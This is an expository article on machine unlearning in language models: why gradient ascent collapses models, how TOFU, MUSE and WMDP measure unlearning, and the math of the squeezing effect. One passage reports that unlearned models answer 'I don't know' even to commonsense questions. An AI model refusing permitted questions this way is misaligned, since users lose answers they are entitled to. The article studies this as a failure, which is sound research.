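# Why Gradient-Ascent Unlearning Collapses Language Models, and Whether Activation-Level Objectives Avoid It

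## What unlearning asks of a model and how it is measured

Machine unlearning is the attempt to remove chosen knowledge from a trained model without retraining it from scratch. Privacy law created much of the demand. Under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, people can ask a company to delete their data, and a language model may have memorized some of it. Authors have also sued over models trained on their books. More recently, safety researchers have wanted to remove detailed knowledge of pathogens and cyberattacks. Deleting the text from the training data and retraining would answer most of these requests, but retraining a large model for each one is too expensive. Developers therefore look for a short extra round of training that has the same effect.

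The simplest method is gradient ascent, which runs ordinary training in reverse on the unwanted text. The model stops producing that text, but it often stops producing anything sensible too, which researchers call collapse. Some newer methods try to avoid this by changing the training objective for the model's output, and others by targeting its activations, the numbers it computes internally.

### From activations to a loss

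A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. *TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) used the language model GPT-4 to invent 200 authors, so that researchers would have facts that no earlier model could have been trained on. One of these authors is Carmen Montenegro. After training on the invented facts, a model should continue the sentence "Carmen Montenegro's genre is" with "historical fiction".

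Each layer of the model computes a vector of numbers, called an activation, for every token it has read. The model uses the final activation to compute a raw score, or logit, for each token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities by raising the constant *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. If only three continuations were possible, with logits of 4 for "historical", 2 for "romance" and 1 for "crime", softmax would give them probabilities of about 84, 11 and 4 percent. Every token contributes to the sum, so "historical" can become less likely if its own logit falls or if the others rise.

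Training measures the model's error with cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the token that actually came next. The loss on "historical" is 0.17 at a probability of 84 percent and would be 4.6 at 1 percent. Gradient descent computes how the loss would change if each weight moved slightly, then shifts all the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. Repeating this over trillions of tokens gives the model nearly all of its knowledge.

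### Two goals under one name

An unlearning problem starts by dividing the data. The forget set holds the text or questions whose knowledge the model should lose, and the retain set holds those on which it should behave as before. Researchers then imagine, and in small experiments actually build, a retrained model: one trained from scratch without the forget set. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, define unlearning by this standard. The unlearned model should behave as if the forget set had never been in its training data. *KUDA* (2026) calls the retrained model the "golden baseline" and puts the requirement as a formula,

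$$\pi_{\text{unlearned}}(y \mid x) \approx \pi_{\text{retrained}}(y \mid x),$$

where π(*y* | *x*) is the probability a model gives to answer *y* after question *x*, and the match should hold for every example in the original data, forgotten or kept.

Other researchers want the knowledge removed as fully as possible, regardless of how a retrained model would behave. In *Large Language Model Unlearning*, Yao, Xu and Liu (2023) aim to move the answers to unwanted prompts as far as possible from the original answers, and they state that this is a different goal from matching a retrained model. Many papers don't separate the two goals as carefully. *UIPE* (2025), for example, calls for complete forgetting in one sentence and for a model indistinguishable from the retrained one in the next.

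Those are different requests, because a retrained model can still get some answers right. A model that had never been trained on Carmen Montenegro would still name a plausible genre, and would sometimes be correct. *MUSE* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024) measured how large this effect can be by training a 7-billion-parameter model on BBC news articles and asking it questions about the articles in the forget set. Its answers scored 63.9 out of 100 for overlap with the correct ones. The retrained model, which had never seen those articles, still scored 33.1. Plain gradient ascent reduced the score to exactly 0, which is perfect if the goal is erasure but 33 points too low if the goal is to match the retrained model.

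The right goal depends on the purpose of the unlearning. Overshooting is a fault when the purpose is privacy. A membership inference attack uses a model's loss on a record to guess whether that record was in the training data. An unusually low loss suggests that it was, and Lee and colleagues point out that an unusually high loss does too. Overshooting is mostly not a problem when the purpose is to remove knowledge about weapons. Nobody minds if the model knows less about enhancing a virus than a retrained model would, and there is usually no retrained model to compare it with. A good result on one goal is therefore weak evidence of success on the other.

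The two goals differ little outside the forget set, where the model should not change. The knowledge there, called non-target knowledge, is vastly larger than any retain set. The part at risk is near-target knowledge, which is legitimate knowledge close in subject to the forget set, such as ordinary virology when the forget set is about dangerous viruses.

### Gradient ascent and the early case for it

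Gradient ascent keeps the usual prediction loss and flips its sign. Zhang and colleagues write the new loss as

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GA}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\,\in\,\text{forget set}}\left[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right],$$

where θ stands for the model's weights and the symbol E for an average over the forget set. Descending on this negated loss is the same as climbing the original one. With each step "historical" becomes a less likely continuation of the sentence about Montenegro.

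Gradient ascent rests on the intuition that, because training lowered the loss on the forget set and the retain set together, raising it on the forget set alone should approximately undo that set's contribution and leave something like the retrained model. This intuition made the method worth trying, but it doesn't guarantee where the weights end up. A true reversal would have to undo each training step at the weights where it originally took place. Ascent instead starts from the finished model and computes new gradients there, with no record of the path training took.

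The first trials looked good, though. In *Knowledge Unlearning for Mitigating Privacy Risks in Language Models*, Jang, Yoon and colleagues (2022) say they were the first to unlearn specific token sequences in language models, which they did by negating the training objective. They picked 32 passages of 200 tokens each that were fairly easy to extract from the training data of GPT-Neo, a family of open models. They then ran gradient ascent until the model could reproduce the passages no better than text it had never seen. Average accuracy on nine general benchmarks fell only from 52.3 to 51.9 percent in the largest version, which has 2.7 billion parameters. In the smallest, with 125 million, it fell from 43.4 to 39.9 percent, and the score on dialogue tasks fell from 9.4 to 2.6. Jang and colleagues concluded that larger models are better at unlearning.

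Training in that experiment stopped once the passages looked like unseen text to the model, a mild criterion close in spirit to matching a retrained model. The experiment also removed only a small amount of text. Removing 128 passages at once substantially reduced general performance at every model size. Splitting the same 128 into four groups of 32 and removing one group after another avoided nearly all of that decline.

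A year later Yao and colleagues gave three reasons for choosing gradient ascent (GA). It needs only examples of bad output, which are much cheaper to collect than examples of good output. It takes about as much compute as ordinary fine-tuning, and less when the forget set is small. Finally, they argued that a large language model "has more capacity to tolerate operations like GA", though they granted that ascent would be too disruptive in small classifiers. This was a response to an existing worry that pushing a model directly away from something is a crude operation with unpredictable effects.

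Their own experiments give the capacity argument little support. They applied ascent to harmful answers in the open model OPT-1.3B. After about 200 batches the loss on those answers had passed 60, a very high value, yet the model still gave harmful responses. It stopped only after about 1,000 batches, and by then it produced nonsense on ordinary factual questions too. Jang and colleagues provide better evidence, since they found less damage in larger models. But that result covers only a few dozen passages, with training stopped early, and larger size did not reduce the damage when they unlearned 128 passages.

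### Adding a retain term

The obvious repair is to keep training on what should stay while pushing away what should go. Nearly every method since has had this form:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}}(\theta) + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}(\theta).$$

The weight λ scales the retain term, so at λ = 0 only the forget term remains. When the forget term is the negated loss, two choices of retain term are common.

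One is the ordinary cross-entropy loss on the retain set. Researchers call this combination gradient difference, because it subtracts the loss on one set from the loss on the other. The alternative is to hold the model to its own former behaviour. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution lies from another and equals zero when the two are identical. The retain term then averages, over the tokens of the retain set,

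$$\mathrm{KL}\left(\pi_{\text{original}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta\right),$$

where both distributions cover the whole vocabulary. Cross-entropy checks one number per position, the probability of the correct token. KL divergence also notices if "romance" and "crime" have traded places further down the list. Yao and colleagues reported that cross-entropy on normal data did not preserve normal performance well, and that KL divergence worked best.

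On the BBC articles, Lee and colleagues found that models trained with gradient ascent and a KL term kept more knowledge of the retain set than those trained with a cross-entropy term, but forgot much less of the forget set. On questions about the retain set, the KL version scored 44.8 and the cross-entropy version 27.3, compared with 55.2 for the original model. On the forget set, the KL version still scored 50.2, far above the retrained model's 33.1, while the cross-entropy version fell to 31.0.

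Either way, the retain term directly protects only the few examples it receives, not the rest of the model's knowledge. Maini and colleagues drew one retain example for each forget example so that the computation needed for unlearning would grow only with the size of the forget set.

### TOFU: forgetting people who never existed

TOFU (Task of Fictitious Unlearning) contains 4,000 question-answer pairs, 20 for each of 200 invented authors. Maini and colleagues fine-tune a model on all of them, then use an unlearning method to remove 1, 5 or 10 percent of the authors (2, 10 or 20). Because the facts exist nowhere else, building the retrained model takes little compute. It only requires fine-tuning the same starting model on the remaining authors. TOFU therefore tests whether the unlearned model matches the retrained one.

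Its score for the forget set, called forget quality, takes some unpacking. For each question, GPT-4 wrote a paraphrase of the true answer and five false answers in the same style, for example that Montenegro's main genre is romance. The truth ratio divides the average probability of the false answers by the probability of the paraphrased true one, after adjusting each for length:

$$R_{\text{truth}} = \frac{\text{average of } P(\text{false answer} \mid \text{question})^{1/\text{length}}}{P(\text{paraphrased true answer} \mid \text{question})^{1/\text{length}}}.$$

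A low ratio means that the model still assigns more probability to the true answer than to false ones, even if it no longer reproduces the exact sentence from training. Computing the ratio for every question in the forget set yields one distribution for the unlearned model and another for the retrained model. The forget quality is the p-value of a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions. A p-value near 1 means the test found no detectable difference between the models, while one below the customary 0.05 means the difference is statistically significant.

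This standard is strict enough that, on the 1 percent task, none of the four methods that Maini and colleagues tried reached a p-value above 0.05, even after ten passes through the data. But a high p-value means only that the test found no difference. *Distribution Preference Optimization* (2025) lists 40 forget questions at 1 percent and 400 at 10 percent, so the same p-value is weaker evidence of a match on the smaller task. Forget quality also doesn't measure whether the model can still write a sentence. On the larger tasks, Maini and colleagues found that the models with high forget quality had become unusable.

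The companion score, model utility, is meant to detect that. It covers three groups of questions at increasing distance from the forget set: questions about the other invented authors, 100 about real authors, and 117 about general world facts. Each group is scored on the probability of the right answer, the overlap between the generated answer and the right one, and a rescaled truth ratio. Model utility is the harmonic mean of all nine scores, so a single low score reduces it sharply. With eight scores at 0.8 and one at 0.01, the ordinary average is 0.71, while the harmonic mean is 0.08. A utility near zero therefore shows that at least one score is near zero, but the others may still be high.

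*Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives* (2025) uses a stricter version of the TOFU test. It excludes 400 of the non-target questions from the unlearning run and evaluates on those, so a method can't improve its score by training on the test questions.

### MUSE: real text and six demands

MUSE replaces invented biographies with text that someone might ask a developer to remove. Its News set uses BBC articles, with 0.8 million tokens to forget and 1.6 million to retain. In its Books set, the model must forget the Harry Potter novels and retain a fan-written encyclopedia about them. Books is the harder test of precision, because the model has to forget the novels but keep its knowledge of the world they describe.

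Lee and colleagues score unlearning on six criteria, three for the data owner and three for the company running the model. An author or other data owner would want the model to stop reproducing passages word for word, to stop answering questions about them, and to show no trace that they were in the training data. The company wants the model to keep its performance on the retain set, to keep it as the forget set grows, and to keep it as requests arrive one after another. To test for traces of the training data, which is the privacy criterion, they compare a membership inference attack on the unlearned model with the same attack on the retrained one, and count a score within 5 points of zero as a pass.

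Separate scores are useful because any one of them can mislead. On News, plain gradient ascent scored 5.2 for privacy leakage, just outside the passing range and better than any other method compared, but the same model scored 0 on the retain set.

### WMDP and MMLU: hazardous knowledge against general knowledge

The third benchmark, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), serves the goal of erasure. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) presents 3,668 four-choice questions as a stand-in for knowledge useful in making weapons. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) counts 1,273 questions in biology and 408 in chemistry, which leaves 1,987 in cybersecurity. Experts wrote questions about the precursors, neighbours and components of dangerous knowledge and left out the most sensitive material so that publishing the test would not help an attacker.

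Unlike TOFU, WMDP tests unlearning on questions that are not in the forget set. The method trains on research papers for biology and on documents from GitHub for cybersecurity, and the effect has to carry over to questions about those subjects. Success means accuracy near 25 percent, the rate expected from guessing, with general ability intact, and there is no comparison with a retrained model. Li and colleagues released the benchmark together with RMU, a method that unlearns by changing activations. In the 2026 report, four recent open models score between 78 and 86 percent on the biology questions before unlearning.

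Most of this research measures general ability with MMLU, which *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020) introduced. It has four-choice questions in 57 subjects, from the humanities to medicine, with at least 100 test questions in each. Guessing earns 25 percent, as on WMDP, and the paper estimates expert performance at about 90 percent. The target on WMDP is 25 percent, but the same score on MMLU means the model has lost all the knowledge the test can detect. A model that has stopped working altogether will score about 25 percent on both, so a WMDP result on its own is very weak evidence of successful unlearning.

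All of these tests remain in use. *Distinguishable Deletion* (Yang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) evaluates its method on TOFU, MUSE and WMDP, and *ICCU* (2026) pairs TOFU and WMDP with MMLU. The pairing with MMLU can miss damage to knowledge near the unlearning target. MMLU includes virology and computer security, the subjects closest to the knowledge WMDP is meant to test for removal, but results are usually reported as one average. If accuracy in virology fell from 55 percent to 25 percent and the other 56 subjects did not change, an average that counts each subject equally would drop by about half a percentage point.

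## What counts as model collapse

Zhang and colleagues gave gradient ascent's failure its usual name, catastrophic collapse. When they ran plain gradient ascent on TOFU, model utility quickly dropped to zero as the KL divergence from the original model rose sharply, even on real-world questions unrelated to TOFU's invented authors. The answers turned into gibberish, and forget quality rose briefly before falling.

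Forget quality peaks and then falls as ascent continues because it measures how closely the unlearned model resembles the retrained one. Ascent first lowers the probability of the true answers toward the retrained model's level, then pushes it below that level.

On a benchmark that rewards erasure, forget scores don't fall back like this, so collapse is easy to mistake for success. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (Di Gennaro, Shevchenko and Yang, 2026) compared plain ascent with gradient difference on the Harry Potter task in MUSE. Both methods scored 0 for reproducing the novels and for answering questions about them. Plain ascent's collapse was visible only on questions about the retain set, where it scored 0, compared with 41 for gradient difference and 69 for the original model.

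Collapse is a rapid loss of general ability during unlearning that ends in repetitive or meaningless output, including on prompts unrelated to the forget set. *Is Gradient Ascent Really Necessary?* (2026) defines it more narrowly, in mathematical terms, as an output distribution that is nearly constant and has low entropy. This means the model puts almost all its probability on the same few tokens regardless of the preceding text. This definition fits the typical output of gradient ascent, which *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) labels "severely repeated tokens", but it fits less well with the fragmented text that the same paper shows for another unlearning method, SCRUB.

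### How fast it happens

Zhang and colleagues ran the two-author TOFU task, which has 40 questions, on Llama-2-7B-chat, using 32 questions per gradient step. Forget quality peaked at the sixth step, when the model had trained on each question about five times at most, and then declined sharply. Adding a cross-entropy retain term did not move the peak. Forget quality also rose and then fell on the 5 and 10 percent tasks.

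In *Crossing the Margin Cliff*, Yin, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran plain ascent on the 10 percent task with a newer and smaller model, the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2. Model utility ended at 0.000 and the output was noise. They also logged a run step by step, starting from a model that had already gone through a different unlearning method. The loss on the retain set climbed into the hundreds within about ten steps. A model that gave every token in Llama 3's vocabulary of roughly 128,000 the same probability would have a loss of about 12 per token. If the logged loss is also a per-token average, the model was doing far worse than uniform guessing, because it was giving nearly all its probability to wrong tokens.

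The evidence is weaker in a study of a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. In *Auditing Reasoning-Trace Memorization Claims after Unlearning with Head-Conditioned Canaries*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on 60 invented authors, each paired with a canary, a distinctive phrase unlikely to appear anywhere else. After unlearning, they gave the model the first six tokens of each phrase and checked whether it produced the whole phrase. With gradient ascent at K = 100, it still produced the whole phrase about 87 percent of the time. From K = 400 onward, it never did, and it also failed every ordinary question about the invented authors. Li, Fan and Zhuang do not say what K counts, but it is most likely training steps.

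All of those questions concern authors that the model should forget, so the zeros could also result from successful unlearning. But the phrases also disappeared from the reasoning, which suggests wider damage because the unlearning loss in this design covers only the final answers. Negative preference optimization (NPO), a gentler variant of ascent, left 83 percent of the phrases in the reasoning even at K = 1,600.

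### A good exam score and unreadable prose

A company might receive removal requests one at a time. Dou, Liu and colleagues (2024) simulated this in *Avoiding Copyright Infringement via Large Language Model Unlearning* by training two open models on ten books from Project Gutenberg and then unlearning one book per request. They tracked MMLU and two tests of generated text. In MT-Bench, another language model grades open-ended answers out of 10. ROUGE-1 measures how many words the model's continuation of a passage shares with the real continuation. The ROUGE-1 scores below are for passages from 100 books that nobody had asked to remove.

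| Model and stage of gradient ascent | MMLU | MT-Bench | ROUGE-1, unrelated books |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, before unlearning | 66% | 8.2 | 0.23 |
| after request 1 | 58% | 8.2 | 0.23 |
| after request 5 | 31% | 7.6 | 0.23 |
| after request 10 | 20% | 7.4 | 0.23 |
| Mistral 7B, before unlearning | 61% | 7.5 | 0.25 |
| after request 1 | 60% | 6.6 | 0.12 |
| after request 2 | 60% | 4.0 | 0.03 |
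| after request 3 | 61% | 3.9 | 0.03 |
| after request 4 | 0% | 0 | 0 |

Dou and colleagues count both models as collapsed, but the two runs look very different. Llama 3.1 lost most of its MMLU score by the fifth request and dropped below the 25 percent expected from guessing by the ninth, so some of the loss may reflect answers in the wrong format. It could still hold a conversation, and its continuations of unrelated books hardly changed. After the tenth request, it had also barely forgotten the book it had just been trained to unlearn, with a ROUGE-1 score of 0.26 against 0.27 before any unlearning. The damage is severe, but it is a poor example of collapse as defined here because the model still wrote readable text.

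Mistral is the harder case to classify, because its MMLU score was intact after two and three requests. A ROUGE-1 score of 0.25 is normal for a fluent continuation that doesn't recite the book, since any two English passages share common words such as "the" and "and". At 0.03, the output shares almost no words with the real text, so it can hardly be English prose. MMLU could fail to detect this because each question needs only a single letter, which a model may get right even if it can't write a paragraph. For practical purposes, Mistral had therefore collapsed by the second request, and after the fourth every score was zero.

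After six unlearning requests using gradient difference, Mistral's MMLU score was unchanged, but its MT-Bench score had fallen to 2.7 and its ROUGE-1 score on unrelated books to 0.05. Showing that an unlearning method preserves general ability therefore requires testing the text a model writes as well as its answers to multiple-choice questions.

Automatic scores for text can also miss poor output. *ReLearn* (2025) points out that ROUGE-L, a relative of ROUGE-1 based on the longest sequence of words two texts share, is sensitive to output length. It also warns that a few very predictable tokens can lower perplexity, the exponential of the average loss on a text, and hide poor quality in the rest. Repetitive text can have low perplexity for this reason, since after fifty copies of a word the fifty-first is easy to predict. A person or a trained classifier therefore has to check what the model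 writes.

### Similar failures with other causes

Elsewhere in machine learning, "model collapse" usually means the gradual loss of variety in a model repeatedly trained on its own output. Rarer kinds of output disappear, and eventually the text becomes repetitive. The end state can resemble the result of gradient ascent, but this collapse comes from ordinary gradient descent and builds up over successive rounds of training. One unlearning method, Partial Model Collapse, deliberately triggers this process for chosen targets. *LLM Ghostbusters* (2026) discusses both meanings of the term.

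Almost any continued training can also slowly erode a model's old knowledge. In the experiment with books, NPO lowered Llama 3.1's MMLU score from 66 percent to 62 after five requests and 55 after ten, while its MT-Bench score stayed around 8. Li, Fan and Zhuang asked the Qwen model 60 general-knowledge questions after NPO. Its accuracy fell from 72 percent to 48 at K = 400, then levelled off at 47. That loss of 25 points is serious, and some of the errors were strange, such as answering a question about the largest mammal with the name of an invented author. But the decline slowed, whereas collapse continues until nothing works, though the difference between them is one of degree.

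A model that refuses too much can have very low utility without having collapsed. Zhang and colleagues found that models trained to answer "I don't know" to questions from the forget set gave the same answer to commonsense questions. That answer is grammatical, and a model of this kind produced no gibberish in the comparison in *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning*. Over-refusal and collapse may still share a cause, since *Unlearners Can Lie* (2026) traces unwarranted "I don't know" answers to gradient ascent and NPO as well. Interpreting a low utility score therefore requires reading the model's answers.

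A model that produces gibberish about the forget set but answers everything else normally has not collapsed. The gibberish is a fault if the goal is to match a retrained model, but it may be acceptable if the goal is erasure. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* reports the share of gibberish among answers to forget-set questions. A high share could mean either that the model has collapsed or that the gibberish is confined to the forget set, and only testing the model on unrelated prompts can show which.

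### Why stopping early is a weak cure

If collapse takes several steps, one remedy is to stop training before it starts. Jang and colleagues did this in 2022 with some success. Zhang and colleagues agree that ascent often needs early stopping in practice, but they found that the right stopping point varies widely between tasks and follows no discernible pattern. Results can also depend heavily on the setup. On TOFU's 10 percent task, Di Gennaro and colleagues found that plain ascent reduced the model utility of a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model from 0.63 to 0.46. Yin and colleagues used the same method on the same task, with a different model and different settings, and utility fell to zero.

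Measurements on the forget set give little warning of collapse, because a healthy model and a damaged one can produce the same result. *Towards Mitigating Excessive Forgetting in LLM Unlearning via Entanglement-Guidance with Proxy Constraint* (2025) found that the loss on the forget set rose past the retrained model's level. A developer could detect this only by comparison with a retrained model, which is usually unavailable. As a substitute, Jang and colleagues stopped unlearning once the passages looked like unseen text. This mostly avoided damage to the model when they unlearned 32 passages, but not when they unlearned 128.

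Monitoring the retain set as well should help. *Exploring Criteria of Loss Reweighting to Enhance LLM Unlearning* (2025) divides training into three stages. The model first forgets the target quickly, then recovers some of the retained information it lost, and finally collapses. The paper recommends stopping in the middle stage, which developers can recognize from training metrics. But this recovery presumably depends on also training on retain data, and even that does not guarantee a stage in which developers can safely stop. In the two-author TOFU run, ascent with a retain term deteriorated immediately after the sixth step. Developers can instead save many versions of the model during training and test each one afterwards, but this takes storage and computing time. It also detects damage only to the abilities they test, and checking only MMLU would have missed the damage to the Mistral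 model.

The best counterexample is MASC, a method from Di Gennaro and colleagues that uses only the forget set to determine when to stop training. At each position in a forget-set text, it compares the logit of the original next token with the combined logits of the model's likeliest alternatives. Training stops once the share of positions where the original token still dominates is small enough, which the method checks on 8 to 16 examples. On the Harry Potter task, the resulting model had a retain score of 65, compared with 69 before unlearning.

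This doesn't solve the problem for gradient ascent, however. MASC trains the model to reduce the quantity that its stopping rule monitors, and it includes a KL retain term. When Di Gennaro and colleagues measured the same quantity during gradient-difference training, it stayed close to its starting value, so the rule would not have stopped that run. Even with MASC, the model can be damaged before the rule stops training. On the BBC articles, the retain score had fallen from 55 to 23 by that point.

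Plain ascent may also have no good stopping point. In the TOFU runs on 5 and 10 percent of the authors, its forget quality never rose above 0.05 at any point Zhang and colleagues measured, so the test could still distinguish even the best of those versions from a retrained model.

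## Why gradient ascent on the loss never settles

Stopping gradient ascent at the right moment is hard partly because ascent never slows down by itself. In ordinary training, the gradient shrinks as the predictions improve, so the weights move less. Under ascent, the gradient grows as the model forgets and stays near its maximum after the model has forgotten the answer. This follows from the formula for cross-entropy loss, so it applies to any model that uses softmax.

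### A loss with no upper limit

Cross-entropy loss is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gives the correct token. It can't fall below zero, but it has no upper limit. Each time *p* falls to a tenth of its value, the loss rises by about 2.3. Softmax never gives a token a probability of exactly zero, so ascent can always raise the loss further.

The lack of an endpoint doesn't necessarily cause trouble. Ordinary training has no endpoint either, because softmax can't give a correct answer a probability of exactly 100 percent. Training keeps raising that answer's logit indefinitely, but more and more slowly. Whether ascent causes trouble therefore depends mainly on how fast it moves once the model has forgotten the answer.

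Write *z*ᵢ for the logit of token *i*, and *y* for the target token, the one that ascent makes less likely. The loss is then

$$-\log p_y = \log \sum_j e^{z_j} - z_y,$$

and its derivative with respect to each logit is

$$\frac{\partial(-\log p_y)}{\partial z_i} = p_i - \mathbb{1}[i=y],$$

where the last symbol equals 1 for the target token and 0 for all others. In other words, the gradient is the list of probabilities minus a one-hot vector, which has a 1 in the target's position and zeros elsewhere. Descent subtracts a multiple of this gradient and ascent adds it.

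Descent pushes the target's probability toward 1, so every entry of the gradient approaches zero. Under ascent that probability approaches zero instead, so the target's entry approaches −1 and the other entries add up to almost 1. The length of the gradient then stays between 1 and √2, the maximum possible, however long the run continues.

The same formula makes ascent slow at the start. If a model predicts the next token of a memorized passage with 99 percent probability, the target's entry is only −0.01, a hundredth of what it will be once the model has forgotten the token. A learning rate high enough to unlearn well-memorized text may therefore be far too high a few steps later. This could be one reason forget quality on TOFU peaked so briefly.

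In a real model, a training step changes the logits by changing the weights. The gradient on the weights is the logit gradient multiplied by the derivatives of the logits with respect to the weights. The logit gradient stays large under ascent, so the weights keep moving unless those derivatives shrink. In the output layer, the derivatives are given by the final activation, and nothing in the loss makes that smaller.

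### Eight steps on three tokens

We can return to the sentence about Carmen Montenegro's genre, now with logits of 2 for "historical" (the target), 1 for "romance" and 0 for "crime". To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume ascent changes the logits directly, with a step size of 1.

Softmax gives the three tokens probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. The first step therefore adds 0.665 − 1 = −0.335 to the logit of "historical", 0.245 to that of "romance" and 0.090 to that of "crime". The new logits are 1.67, 1.24 and 0.09. Repeating the calculation gives these values:

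| Steps taken | Logit of "historical" | Logit of "romance" | Logit of "crime" | Probability of "historical" | Probability of "romance" | Probability of "crime" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 66.5% | 24.5% | 9.0% |
| 1 | 1.67 | 1.24 | 0.09 | 53.7% | 35.2% | 11.1% |
| 2 | 1.20 | 1.60 | 0.20 | 35.1% | 52.1% | 12.9% |
| 3 | 0.55 | 2.12 | 0.33 | 15.2% | 72.7% | 12.2% |
| 4 | −0.30 | 2.84 | 0.45 | 3.8% | 88.1% | 8.1% |
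| 5 | −1.26 | 3.73 | 0.53 | 0.7% | 95.4% | 3.9% |
| 6 | −2.25 | 4.68 | 0.57 | 0.1% | 98.3% | 1.6% |
| 7 | −3.25 | 5.66 | 0.59 | 0.01% | 99.4% | 0.6% |
| 8 | −4.25 | 6.66 | 0.59 | 0.002% | 99.8% | 0.2% |

The first step lowers the logit of "historical" by a third of a point. The eighth lowers it by one point, although the model already gives the word almost no probability by then. The length of the gradient rises from 0.42 at the start to 1.41 after eight steps. From then on, the logit of "historical" falls by almost 1 per step and the logit of "romance" rises by almost 1, so the loss climbs by about 2 per step. The loss is 10.9 after eight steps and would pass 60 at step 33.

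Eight steps of descent from the same starting point would raise the probability of "historical" to 93 percent, and the ninth would add only 0.07 to its logit. A few extra steps of descent have little effect, but each extra step of ascent has as much effect as the one before.

Suppose a retrained model would give "historical" a probability of 30 percent. Ascent passes that value between the second and third steps. Its gradient is still growing at that point, and the loss contains nothing that would stop it there.

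### Where the lost probability goes

The logit of "crime" rises at every step, yet its probability peaks at 12.9 percent and then falls to 0.2. This happens because ascent raises the logit of each surviving token in proportion to that token's own probability, so "romance" always gains more. At every step, with step size η, the odds of "romance" against "crime" grow by a factor of

$$e^{\eta\,(p_{\text{romance}} - p_{\text{crime}})}.$$

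"Romance" was 2.7 times as likely as "crime" at the start and about 430 times as likely after eight steps.

Ren and Sutherland (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, describe a squeezing effect. They prove that, in a classifier where only the output layer is trained, an ascent step always lowers the probability of the target and raises that of the most likely other option. What happens to the remaining options depends on the starting distribution. If it is flat, they all gain equally. If one option already dominates, the rest tend to lose probability to it.

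The effect is stronger when the target is already unlikely. Ren and Sutherland simulated a classifier with 50 classes, a handful of which held most of the probability. When they applied ascent to the most likely class, its probability moved to three other likely classes and the rest hardly changed. When they applied it to a class with a probability of roughly 1 in 100,000, the most likely class gained sharply and all the others fell, including those three. Unlearning by gradient ascent reaches the second situation once it succeeds, because every further step then acts on an answer that already has a very low probability.

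Squeezing is consistent with the repetitive output of collapsed models. If one token has nearly all the probability, the model will choose it almost every time, and if the same token also dominates at the next position, the model will repeat it.

Ren and Sutherland's language-model evidence comes from direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers, making the preferred one more likely and the rejected one less likely. Over eight passes through the data, the log-probability of the model's top choices, summed over a response, rose from −113 to −63. The other kinds of response they tracked became less likely, eventually including the preferred answers.

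They also tested the explanation by training one model on the rejected answers as well as the preferred ones before DPO, so that the rejected answers were no longer unlikely when DPO began. Other responses then lost probability more slowly, as the explanation predicts. After four passes of DPO, ChatGPT preferred this model's answers to the standard model's in 69 percent of comparisons, and Claude did so in 60 percent.

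This is good evidence that squeezing happens in language models, but DPO is milder than gradient ascent. DPO also raises the probability of the preferred answer, and its gradient shrinks once training has widened the gap between the two answers' probabilities. Plain gradient ascent does neither, so squeezing should be stronger there. Ren (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, attributes squeezing more generally to "improperly applied gradient ascent".

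Evidence from unlearning only partly fits this explanation. *Unlearners Can Lie* examined the first token that unlearned models produced when answering WMDP biology questions. After gradient ascent and related methods, the distribution over that token had very low entropy, with almost all the probability on a few tokens. These models also often chose the last of five options, "I don't know", and did so about as often when an irrelevant sentence replaced it. Shuffling the options reduced the rate to about the 20 percent expected from chance, so the models had been responding mostly to the option's position.

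Squeezing predicts this narrow distribution. It also predicts that probability will concentrate on the token that was already most likely, but *Unlearners Can Lie* found that it often concentrated on rare or irrelevant tokens. One possible reason is that Ren and Sutherland's proof keeps the model's internal features fixed. Unlearning usually changes the earlier layers too, which can change the ranking of tokens before squeezing amplifies the top one. The theory therefore explains the narrowing better than it explains which tokens gain probability.

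### A proof that the drift is linear

Zhang and colleagues attribute collapse to how fast ascent diverges, and they prove how fast that is in a simple model, logistic regression with two classes. Let *X* be the matrix whose rows are the *n* inputs in the forget set, θ₀ the starting weights, and θₜ the weights after *t* ascent steps of size η. Their theorem says that

$$C_1\,\frac{\eta\,t}{\sqrt{n}} \;\le\; \lVert X(\theta_t-\theta_0)\rVert \;\le\; C_2\,\frac{\eta\,t}{\sqrt{n}},$$

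where *C*₁ and *C*₂ are positive constants that do not depend on *t*. Twice as many steps take the model roughly twice as far, with no slowing. The theorem states the distance in a norm weighted by the forget inputs, which is the quantity in the middle of this formula. *X*(θₜ − θ₀) lists how much the logit of each forget example has changed, so the theorem measures how far the weights have moved by the effect on the forget set.

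The proof assumes that the forget set has no more examples than the model has weights, and that its inputs are linearly independent. The starting weights and the inputs must have limited size, and no input can be close to zero. The inputs must also be nearly orthogonal, meaning that the inner product of any two is at most a small constant divided by *n*. The steps are plain gradient steps of fixed size, with no retain term.

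The proof relies mainly on two of these assumptions. Because the starting weights and inputs have limited size, the model's initial predictions can't be completely certain, so the first push on each logit has at least some fixed size. Near-orthogonality ensures that the pushes from all the other examples cancel at most half of an example's own, so the first step moves each logit in the direction that makes the correct label less likely. The next push is then at least as large, so the same argument applies to every later step, and the logit moves by at least a fixed amount each time.

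In the same setting, NPO drifts only in proportion to the logarithm of the number of steps. Zhang and colleagues believe that some divergence is probably unavoidable in unlearning, and that the problem with ascent is how fast it diverges.

A language model satisfies few of these assumptions, so the theorem doesn't prove that language models diverge linearly. But similar divergence may occur without them. Zhang and colleagues ran a simulation with 200 forget examples and only 128 trainable weights, which breaks the first assumption. They chose learning rates that kept training stable for all 2,000 steps. The model's predictions on the retain set still kept moving further from those of a retrained model, with or without a retain term.

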